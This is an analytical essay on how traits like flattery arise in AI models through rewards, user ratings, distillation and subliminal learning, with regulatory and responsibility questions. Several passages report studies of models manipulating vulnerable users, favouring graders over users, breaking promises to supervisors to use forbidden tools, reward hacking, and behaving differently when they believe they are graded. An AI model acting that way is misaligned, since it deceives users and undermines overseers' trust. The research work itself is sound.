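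Before November 2025, OpenAI had little reason to count mentions of goblins in its models' responses. Afterwards, counting them in each new model would have been easy, and OpenAI might have discovered the problem with the Nerdy reward earlier by comparing rewarded responses, as it eventually did. Whether *reasonable* checks could have prevented the later increases depends on the stakes. A developer should look much harder for behaviour that might damage people's relationships than for an odd choice of metaphor. Better forecasting methods could also raise the standard for what counts as reasonable by making more checks practical.

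### When no single person approved the result

"No developer chose this trait" could mean that no employee chose it, or that the company as a whole did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* explains that collective responsibility attaches blame to a group itself rather than to its individual members. A company might therefore be responsible for a trait even if everyone who worked on the model could honestly deny having chosen it.

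Ethicists call a related difficulty the problem of many hands. According to *The problem of many hands* (Oxford University Press), an engineering team may be jointly responsible for a bad outcome even though it is hard to assign a share to each member. Aristotle held that people are responsible for what they do if they decide voluntarily and know what they are doing. An engineer who approves one small change decides voluntarily but may not know what it will do when combined with everyone else's changes.

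OpenAI tested the changes in the April update separately, and each looked beneficial. Even so, flattery could get through such a process. Suppose three changes each raise the share of flattering replies by two percentage points, and the company's test can only detect increases of three points or more. Each change would pass, but if the effects add up, the combined model's share would rise by six points, which the same test would detect. A company can therefore test each change carefully and still release a more flattering model if it doesn't test them together.

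OpenAI evaluated the combined model, though not for sycophancy, and then decided to launch it. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of climate change, where countless people contribute to the warming and nobody approves the total. OpenAI's case is different because the company approved the model that combined the separate contributions, even if no one there approved the flattery, and it could have decided not to release it.

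Different OpenAI employees also held different clues. It would be a stretch to say that the company foresaw the flattery unless someone with influence over the update had actually combined these clues and expected the result. But the scattered knowledge strengthens the claim that the flattery was preventable, because getting colleagues to share their concerns before a launch is a fairly ordinary check.

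Van de Poel and colleagues define the problem of many hands as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that may be morally problematic. Whether it is problematic depends partly on why people are assigning responsibility. It may be unfair to single out an engineer to blame for the April update if that engineer could not have known the combined effect, but a company that wants to prevent the next failure can give someone that job. OpenAI has since committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch. This should make it harder for a known trait to reach the public without anyone deciding to accept it, though approval cannot cover traits that nobody has noticed.

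### What a behaviour specification can prove

A behaviour specification is useful evidence of a developer's aims. When OpenAI released the April update, its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so the model's flattery conflicted with a published goal. This counts against the idea that OpenAI aimed for flattery, but it is not conclusive, because a company can publish one aim and pursue another, and its employees may disagree about which goals matter most.

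The same document weakens the argument that OpenAI could not have prevented the flattery, because it discourages sycophancy and so shows that the company already recognised the danger. OpenAI says the experts who tried the model before launch had "internalized the Model Spec", and part of their job was to judge whether the model's answers fitted its values. Even so, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. OpenAI later acknowledged that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests of whether models met them.

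The lack of a rule about a trait proves much less, because no specification could mention every verbal habit a model might develop. Having no rule about goblins would not show that a developer wanted the model to mention them, or that it was indifferent to them. Broad instructions are only slightly better evidence. A rule that a model should be warm could encourage both kindness and flattery, and a developer could later cite it to defend either one.

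The date of a specification matters too, because a developer can revise it to fit a model it has already built. Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot flatters people and then adds a line saying that the chatbot should be "affirming". The new wording could show that the company decided to keep the trait, but not that it aimed for flattery during training. An investigator looking for evidence of the original aim would need the version in force when the company designed the training, and ideally the internal instructions for the people or models that scored answers.

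### The European Union's rule

The EU AI Act avoids some of these questions by not requiring intention. Its *Chapter II* bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the ..." of people. The ban applies only if the system also seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

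The European Commission reads the word "purposefully" broadly, although it seems to require intention. Under its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban can cover systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A system might learn to manipulate from examples in its training data, or because manipulation earns better scores in training on human feedback. The provider's intention to distort behaviour is "a sufficient, but not a necessary, condition". One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that exploits people's vulnerabilities and steers them into dangerous exercise, although its provider meant to promote healthy habits.

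The European Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. Providers of general-purpose systems should also build in safeguards against harmful behaviour they can reasonably foresee, if the measures are feasible and proportionate. A provider's position may therefore depend more on what it checked than on what it intended. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, adds that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider could not control or reasonably foresee.

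These guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The ban took effect in February 2025, but about a year later no authority had announced any action under the Act's list of prohibited practices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. It is therefore uncertain how a court would treat flattery that a model had learned from users' ratings. Ordinary flattery would probably fall short of significant harm, but a model that urged vulnerable people towards dangerous decisions might not. Goblin metaphors would fall outside the ban even if a developer had deliberately asked for them.

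In 2026, the EU added to its list of prohibited AI practices without changing the ban on manipulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A provider breaks the rule if the system's intended purpose is to produce such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse.

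This test requires providers to anticipate what their systems will do, and it comes close to combining three senses of "chosen": stating an aim, failing to take reasonable precautions, and leaving a known problem in place. The European Union applies a narrower test to deployers, the people and organisations that use a system professionally. They break the new rule only if they use the system for the purpose of producing the banned material.

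## Separating the effect of users' judgements from the effect of the measure

What a developer knew is relevant to whether it chose a trait, but it does not show what caused the trait. For example, OpenAI might have expected users' ratings to produce flattery when the flattery came from a system prompt. Finding the cause requires changing one part of the process, keeping the rest the same, and seeing whether the trait changes. When a model trains partly on users' ratings, the obvious parts to change are the users' judgements and the measure the developer builds from them.

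### Four combinations of users and weights

Suppose a model can give a candid answer or a flattering one, and training favours whichever earns the higher reward. Users' ratings again have weight w in the reward, and the primary score has weight 1 − w. The candid answer has a primary score of 0.8 and a user score of 0.5. The flattering answer has a primary score of 0.5 and a user score of 0.9. Because the flattering answer's primary score is 0.3 lower and its user score is 0.4 higher, training favours it when 0.4w is greater than 0.3(1 − w), which is when w exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

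Now compare weights of 0.2 and 0.6, first with these users and then with users who give both answers 0.5.

| | Users prefer flattery | Users rate both answers 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.2 | Candid answer wins, 0.74 to 0.58 | Candid answer wins, 0.74 to 0.50 |
| w = 0.6 | Flattering answer wins, 0.74 to 0.62 | Candid answer wins, 0.62 to 0.50 |

The developer chooses flattery in only one of the four cells, where the weight is higher and users like flattery. Either the lower weight or indifferent users would have been enough to prevent it, so the developer and the users can each truthfully say that it would not have happened without the other.

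In this example, there is no single way to divide the flattery between the users and the weight, because each one's share depends on which changes first. With indifferent users and a weight of 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.24. In the cell where flattery wins, it leads by 0.12, so the total swing is 0.36. If the weight changes first, it accounts for 0.12 of the swing and the users for 0.24. If the users change first, they account for 0.08 and the weight for 0.28.

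Averaging the two orders attributes 44% of the swing to the users. But if the comparison had started from a weight of 0 instead of 0.2, the same method would attribute 29% to them. The users, the final weight and the resulting model would be the same, so the drop comes only from the choice of starting point.

A faulty automated grader could reward flattery whatever users say. Suppose it supplies the primary score and gives the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. Flattery then wins in all four cells, even with indifferent users. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) draws a similar contrast between rewards that reflect people's judgements and rewards in a sandbox. A sandbox is a closed environment where an automated scorer checks only whether an AI agent completed its task. People design it but do not judge what the agent does there. The goblins in GPT-5 would fit the sandbox case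 if no human ratings went into the Nerdy reward.

### Two swap tests

The four cells suggest two experiments. One keeps the measure and changes the users, and the other keeps the users and changes the measure.

Keeping the measure the same means asking users for the same kind of feedback, giving it the same weight and training in the same way. The scores may still differ, because the new users may judge differently. Meta, for instance, could train a second predictor on hearts from another group and give it the same weight as the first. Both groups should judge answers to the same prompts. Otherwise, a group that often asks for emotional support might produce a warmer model because of its prompts rather than its judgements.

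If the trait changes when the users change, their judgements made a difference, but if it doesn't, they may still matter at another weight. In the example, swapping the users at a weight of 0.2 leaves the candid answer ahead, while the same swap at 0.6 reverses the result. An investigator who wants to explain a real model should therefore swap users at the weight its developer used.

The tests can also miss a cause when the users and the grader both favour flattery. With the faulty grader, flattery wins whichever users take part and whichever of the two weights the developer picks, so it would seem that neither matters if a test recorded only the winner. The size of flattery's lead is more informative. At a weight of 0.6, the lead falls from 0.36 to 0.12 when the users become indifferent.

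### Changing the users

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, ran an experiment close to the first test. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%, and also trained models without any suggestions. They repeated each condition three times and used the same arithmetic problems across conditions.

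They then tested every model on 512 questions, asking each question with two different wrong suggestions to see whether the answer followed the suggestion. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Suggestions had almost no effect on models whose training suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or on models trained without suggestions.

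On questions with four options, following a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than guessing, but following one that is right half the time earns twice as much reward. For a model that is bad at arithmetic, deferring to the user may be the easiest way to improve its score.

This experiment does not directly test users' judgements, because users supplied suggestions rather than ratings. But it shows that training with a grader can make a model defer to users even when no user rates its answers, if what users say in their prompts helps predict the right answer. If a model agrees too readily, that alone does not show that user ratings were responsible.

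Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, because the trait spreads along with something the reward does favour. They compare it to Dmitry Belyaev's silver fox experiment, which began in 1959. Belyaev bred the foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails.

To track such traits, the researchers derived the Price equation for a training step:

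change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of ω · Δs.

Here s is how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that response's probability. Δs is any change in the response's own trait score, which is zero for flattery because the same text is equally flattering before and after the step. If one response in five flatters and a step makes each of these responses 1.5 times as likely, the share of flattering responses rises from 20% to 30%, and the covariance is 0.1.

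In the arithmetic experiment, the sum of these covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in sycophancy. The researchers present the equation as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast future ones. It doesn't show why a response became more likely, so it cannot by itself separate users' judgements from the developer's decisions.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others appropriately.

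A model that can tell users apart may learn to treat a small minority differently, which complicates the idea that pooled ratings push a model towards what most users like. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, about 20 would involve vulnerable users, so an average over the whole sample could easily hide the problem. Anyone running the first swap test should therefore report results separately for different kinds of user. But simulated users can't show how common vulnerable people are in practice, because the researchers decided how many to include.

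Shapira and colleagues suggest a comparison that would isolate users' judgements more cleanly. They conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts than when someone else rates them. A person with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that repeats it, while an independent rater is less likely to share the mistake. Chatbot users who click thumbs-up are usually rating answers to their own prompts. A developer could have prompt writers and independent raters rate the same answers, train a reward model on each set of ratings, and compare the results.

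### Changing the measure

Meta's experiment with hearts is a real example of the second test. Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, using scores from the same predictor, trained on the same users' reactions. They assigned users to the versions at random, so differences in who used each version are unlikely to explain the extra hearts and goodbyes.

Changing the weight on hearts changes the relative importance of everything else. Adding a weight of 0.3 for hearts reduced helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to about 54%. Some of the fall in helpfulness scores may therefore have come from less training on helpfulness rather than from users' preferences. Adding a meaningless score with the same weight instead of hearts would help separate the two effects, because it would reduce helpfulness's share by the same amount without reflecting any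 preference.

Meta could also have built a different measure from the same users' feedback. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that person still being active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same difference in the share of thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. The researchers report no model trained on thumbs-up for comparison. If people are less inclined to leave a thumbs-up than a heart at the end of a conversation, such a model might have been rewarded less for saying goodbye early.

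The team also tried to change what users contributed. Its predictor sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely react warmly to them. Removing some of these examples from the predictor's training data reduced the bias only slightly, so the team kept them and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Safety scores still fell by similar amounts at both of the weights given to hearts.

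Meta tested different weights in only one column of the four cells. Its experiment shows that the weight mattered with these users, but nobody ran the other swap test, which would train a model at the same weight on hearts from people with different habits. The goodbyes might have disappeared if users had left hearts in the middle of conversations, but only that test could confirm it.

### How a preference becomes a trait

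The condition that Shapira and colleagues proved for sycophancy also shows how judgements and measures combine. It concerns the covariance between agreement and reward across the answers a model might give to the same prompt. Light optimisation increases agreement if this covariance is positive. For answers that either agree with a user's false belief or correct it, the condition becomes

change in agreement ≈ β · p · (1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

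The developer sets β, the strength of optimisation, and the starting model determines p, how often it already agrees. If β is 0.2 and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward on average, a model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time will agree about 1.6 percentage points more often. With the same users and the same measure, a model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time would change by about 0.1 percentage points.

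The starting model is therefore a third cause that neither swap test varies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar rule for forecasting how behaviours change during reinforcement learning. The rule multiplies a behaviour's starting frequency by its average advantage under the reward and by a constant for the training recipe. The product predicted the changes better than the starting frequency alone.

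If the reward is a weighted sum of scores, the covariance can be split into one part for each score. In the four-cell example, at a weight of 0.6 and with users who prefer flattery, the primary score reduces flattery's lead by 0.12 and the user score increases it by 0.24. The push towards flattery therefore comes from the user score. But the 0.24 is the weight of 0.6 multiplied by the users' preference of 0.4, so we still can't use it to divide responsibility between the developer and the users.

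Stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nineteen out of twenty agreeing answers score 0 and the twentieth scores 5, so correcting answers score higher on average. Even if users' ratings are identical in both cases, training with β at 0.1 reduces the odds of agreement by about 7%, while training with β at 1 roughly triples them, because stronger optimisation gives much more weight to the rare agreeing answers that score 5.

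The method of turning votes into scores can make a similar difference. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction. They favour the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons, but only 1% in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of all the votes. But reward models usually learn from the log-odds of each preference, which makes one overwhelming defeat count for more than several narrow wins. The average log-odds is slightly below zero, so the reward model would give the correction a higher score than the average agreeing answer.

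Shapira and colleagues also tested their condition on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct information, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

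The researchers then used best-of-n sampling with an ordinary model. Choosing from more candidates made the final answer more sycophantic on prompts where the scores favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The scores therefore predicted the direction of change well, but this was not a user swap, because the two groups of prompts contained different questions and the experiment didn't test whether different raters would have changed the scores.

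### Pleasing users or pleasing the grader

Even if users' ratings caused a model to flatter, it may have learned either a simple habit of praising people or to flatter because it predicts that doing so will earn a good rating. The behavioural selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, helps explain why these two possibilities are hard to tell apart.

In the model, training selects among "cognitive patterns", the internal processes that drive an AI's behaviour. The model predicts which patterns will last from the consequences of the actions they produce. An action earns a reward, the reward changes the AI's parameters, and the change gives some patterns more influence over how the released AI behaves. A pattern does well if its actions lead to its own selection, for whatever reason.

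One such pattern might aim directly at reward. Another might pursue some long-term goal and seek reward only to stay influential until it can act on that goal. A third might be a collection of habits that happened to score well, such as flattery. All three could produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour after release. If users began to prefer blunt answers, a model with a flattering habit would keep flattering them until further training changed it, while a model that aimed at good ratings might become blunt as soon as it learned of the change.

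The behavioural selection model explains little about how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them. It also doesn't determine which pattern a particular AI has, so researchers have to find that out by experiment.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed such an experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and news articles, in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy adopted the style that the grader preferred in that copy's documents, this suggested that the model put the grader's preferences ahead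 of users' preferences.

The researchers needed the conflict because describing one preference at a time had failed. Models often assumed that the other parties wanted the same thing, so it was unclear whom a model was trying to please. They tested the improved method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tests. The researchers suspect that this model hadn't learned its preference firmly enough.

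They then examined four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The balance among the other three changed comparatively little.

In a test with more serious stakes than coding style, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% of the time when they said the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

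Reward-hacking training, in which a model learns to cheat tests for a higher score, had a similar effect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted its coding style towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to cheat shifted by 86. The training increased Kimi K2.5's shift from 2 to 15 points.

These results support the first view for training with automated graders. If a model has learned to follow the grader, users' wishes will affect its behaviour only when it predicts that the grader will take them into account. The results are less relevant to GPT-4o's flattery, because thumbs ratings were part of the reward, so the same answer would often have pleased users and earned a high reward. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the coding settings they tested.

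A model may behave this way only when it thinks it is being graded. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most badly designed tasks they could find. The model often cheated on graded work but still refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. It became willing to help with such requests when a prompt said it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. A tester who tried only ordinary conversations could therefore have missed the effect of the faulty graders.

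### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The mix of training tasks can also affect which traits spread, even if users' tastes and the scores for individual answers stay the same. *Physics of RL*, a post based on a simple mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose a developer divides training equally among 100 kinds of task. A strategy that works on all of them can gain from 100 times as much training as a trick that works on only one. The general strategy may therefore end up more common than any of the tricks, even if it starts out much rarer.

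In the post's model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate however rare it is at first. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. But a strategy can be widely useful without being reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic probably generalises well too. Varied training may strengthen honest skills as well as the tendency to please graders, and which grows faster depends on how easily the model can learn each.

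A developer running the swap tests should therefore keep the mix of tasks the same. Suppose it adds users' ratings and a hundred new kinds of coding problem in one update, and the next version flatters more. If removing both made the flattery disappear, the developer still wouldn't know which had caused it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. Van der Weij and colleagues verified it across different reinforcement learning set-ups and models. They want researchers to be able to use measurements to test explanations of why traits spread, because most current arguments are qualitative.

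### What outsiders can test

Researchers outside a company can't usually retrain its commercial models, but they can test whether a proposed cause is plausible. They can do this inexpensively by writing pairs of answers that contain the same information, one with flattery and one without, and scoring them with public reward models. This would show whether measures of that kind tend to favour flattery, but not whether a particular company used one.

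Outsiders can also run both swap tests on small open models. They could collect ratings of the same answers from two groups of people, train a reward model on each set of ratings, and then use each reward model at two weights. That would fill in all four cells with real ratings. Soubki and colleagues needed only 1,600 questions and 12,800 responses for each training run, though training the reward models would also require many ratings. A small model might not respond like a commercial one, but the experiment could show whether flattery came from users' tastes, the weight, or only the two together.

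Some developers publish intermediate versions of their models, which lets outsiders study real training runs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the findings about o3 using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. vigji did not find the effect. This counts against assuming that such training always produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the original result, since the models and their training differed.

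Outsiders can put the same questions to successive versions of a closed model such as ChatGPT and measure how a trait changes, but they cannot tell from this alone whether the developer changed the ratings, the weight or something else. Describing a conflict between users and graders in the prompt cannot reliably replace training on invented documents, because a capable model may recognise the test. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict as a test and wrote the code that users supposedly wanted.

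A developer could make outside checks much easier, without publishing its users' conversations, by releasing the weight on each reward signal and each signal's scores for a few hundred pairs of candid and flattering answers. OpenAI did a similar comparison internally when it traced the goblins to the Nerdy reward. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, these figures would show whether the thumbs ratings favoured flattery and whether the other signals opposed it. But OpenAI would have to collect ratings from different users and train the model again to find out what effect those ratings would have had.

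## Whether later versions inherit the trait

Retraining GPT-4o with different ratings could show why that version flattered people, but not whether later versions would flatter because GPT-4o did or because the developer trained them the same way. The difference matters because selection can build up a trait over many versions only if each version passes some of it on to the next. Without inheritance, keeping the more flattering of two versions has no effect on later ones.

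The same user preference can increase flattery by different amounts, depending on how much of the trait later versions inherit. Suppose a developer trains several candidates in each round and, because of users' reactions, keeps one whose share of flattering replies is 5 percentage points above the candidates' average. If candidates inherit nothing from the previous version, the one kept will always be 5 points above the original rate. If they inherit half of the previous version's increase over the original rate, the increase levels off at 10 points, because by then each round loses as much as selection adds. If they inherit nine tenths, it levels off at 50 points.

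### Inheritance and re-creation

Later versions can share a trait with earlier ones without inheriting it from them. A developer that optimises every version for the same proxy may re-create the trait each time.

| How the developer trained both versions | Parent's score | Successor's score |
|---|---|---|
| With a user-rating reward | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| With a user-rating reward | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Without it | 0.20 | 0.15 |
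| Without it | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Parents and successors both average 0.35. To find how strongly successors follow their parents, multiply each parent's distance from the average by its successor's distance, add the four products, and divide by the sum of the parents' squared distances:

slope = 0.16 / 0.17 ≈ 0.94.

With the rating reward, the parents at 0.60 and 0.50 have successors with identical scores, and the same is true of the two parents without it. The slope within each group is zero, so a developer that kept the 0.60 version instead of the 0.50 version would get no extra flattery in the next one. Across all four parents, a difference of 0.10 corresponds to an average difference of about 0.09 between successors. Taken alone, this would suggest nearly complete inheritance, and it easily meets Lewontin's requirement of a correlation between parents and offspring, but the resemblance comes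 from the shared proxy.

Tall plants may have tall offspring because height is inherited or because their seeds fall in the same rich soil. Biologists can measure how much of the difference in height is inherited by growing seeds from tall and short plants in the same soil. The equivalent for AI models would be to take one model that flatters users and one that doesn't, train a successor from each in exactly the same way, and compare how much the successors flatter users.

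Even then, a zero slope could be misleading. A strong reward might push every successor to the same level regardless of what it had inherited, so the inherited part would show only after the developer removed the reward. The distinction matters in practice at that point, because removing the reward should stop a trait that each round of training re-creates, but an inherited trait may survive in the model's parameters or in the data.

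A version may also pass on the proxy itself. If a developer keeps the rating reward because users liked a flattering version, the next version flatters partly because the earlier one did, even if the two share no parameters or data. The trait is then inherited through the developer's decision. If the developer would have kept the same reward anyway, the trait is re-created rather than inherited. GPT-4o's influence on the warmth of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 could be an example of inheritance through a developer's decision.

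### Continued training and reused outputs

A later version inherits traits most directly when a developer continues training the same parameters. The new version starts with all the old version's traits and keeps those that further training doesn't change.

The fine-tuning experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* rarely strengthened a trait, but the researchers also tested direct preference optimisation. They gave one set of models a superstitious optimism and another a mystical, effusive tone. Each training cycle then treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Both traits generally grew, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's parameters. They mostly held steady or faded when each cycle restarted from the original model, even though the preferred answers still came from the previous cycle's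 model.

Neither a consistent preference nor reusing outputs was enough by itself to make the traits grow. They grew reliably when the researchers combined the preference with continued training. But no users took part, and the researchers assumed that people would always prefer the newest model. Real users might stop preferring it once a trait became tiresome. The mystical models ended up writing in short, repetitive sentences, which a developer would probably notice.

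Reused outputs can still pass a trait through many rounds of training. With enough data, the mystical tone lasted through at least 20 rounds of supervised fine-tuning, even though each round began with a fresh copy of the original model. In its account of the goblins, OpenAI mentions that a model's outputs can end up in preference data as well as fine-tuning data.

### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This process, called distillation, can give a smaller or cheaper model some of the teacher's abilities. The student will copy habits that are visible in the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that it can also acquire traits that are not mentioned in the data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

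Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with the original code. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They collected 30,000 completions, removed any that were malformed or referred to the animal, and kept 10,000. They then trained a student, a copy of the original model, on these numbers and asked it to name its favourite animal. They trained a control student the same way on numbers from a teacher with no instruction about animals.

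The control helps distinguish a trait the student inherits from its teacher from one that the student's own training re-creates. Both students have the same starting parameters and training procedure, with no reward for liking animals. If they differ by more than chance, the cause must be the teacher's trait.

The effect can be very large. When van der Weijden and colleagues extended the test to politicians, an open Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. The teacher's preference was hard to detect in the numbers. For a teacher that favoured pandas, a simple classifier could barely distinguish its sequences from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53, where 0.50 is chance.

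The effect is also inconsistent. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals. The Ministral model showed almost no effect with any trait. The effect was generally weaker when the researchers replaced numbers with chess moves.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their tests, subliminal learning was strongest with a medium-sized addition and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, one Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers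 with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect in Pythia-160M, a very small model, when all its parameters were trained. The effect therefore does not require LoRA, though LoRA may still explain the results in larger models.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student must be copies of the same model for a preference to transfer, as Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested. They counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. Among the Pythia models, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student began as the same model, and in 19% when they had different initial parameters and had seen their training data in a different order. Between models with different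 architectures, it happened in 14%. The typical gain in these successful runs was about 35 percentage points for copies of the same model, but only 0.8 points for different Pythia models and 2.5 points for different architectures. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

Traits passed between different models more consistently when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, not just from the words it chose. With this method, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The probabilities contain more information than the text, since they can favour "bear" even where the word never appears. Companies can easily use this method with their own models, but a rival that sees only a chatbot's replies usually cannot.

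Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three Qwen teachers to prefer owls, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers each teacher generated. Each student then generated the numbers used to train the next fresh copy. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model mentioned no owls in 300 answers.

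These three chains probably show the effect at its strongest, because the researchers chose two of the teachers for how much of their output passed the filter. In another chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so little of its output passed the filter and the trait died out. In the successful chains, the trait faded slowly without selection. For such a trait to spread, selection would have to favour it by more than it lost in each generation.

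A test could also miss a trait that a model still carries. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models mentioned no owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction that distinguished the owl-loving teachers from the original model. The researchers then added the internal changes from one of the tenth-generation models to the original model, which began mentioning owls even without the prompt.

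Liking owls is a much simpler trait than flattery, and none of these experiments involved a commercial chatbot. But they show that removing telltale words from reused data, as OpenAI did with its creature words, may leave part of a habit behind. The risk should be greatest when the data comes from a model closely related to the new one, as it usually does inside a company.

### Copying between companies

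Distillation can also carry habits from one company's model to another's. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) reports training a Qwen model on 200 records of tool use by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the two models' tool use rose from 0.59 to 0.72 by one measure and from 0.42 to 0.65 by another. Similar behaviour alone would be weaker evidence of copying, since two companies may optimise their models for the same tests.

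A student model may copy its teacher's habits in different proportions. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a coding model trained on records of Claude's work. The student used every kind of action its teacher used but relied more heavily on a few. Distillation can therefore exaggerate some of a teacher's habits and weaken others, even if nobody prefers the result.

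A company can copy a rival's methods instead of its outputs. If it notices that a flattering chatbot is popular and adds its own reward for thumbs-up ratings, its model may start to flatter without having learned from the rival's model. The company's own training re-created the flattery, but the rival's success still caused it. Hendrycks describes this kind of imitation between competitors.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

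Developers share models on the website Hugging Face, where anyone can download a model, modify it and publish the result. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected information about 1.86 million of these models and used the developers' own records to connect modified models to their parents. Some family trees were nearly 40 generations deep.

The researchers compared models by their metadata, such as their listed languages, licences and tasks. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, as inheritance would predict. But siblings, models fine-tuned from the same parent, were on average more alike than parents and children.

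Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If each child changed a random tenth of its parent's traits, it would share 90% of them with its parent but only about 81% with a sibling. Siblings can share more than that only if developers tend to make the same changes to a parent. Part of the resemblance therefore comes from changes made to the models rather than from inheritance, as with the shared reward in the flattery example.

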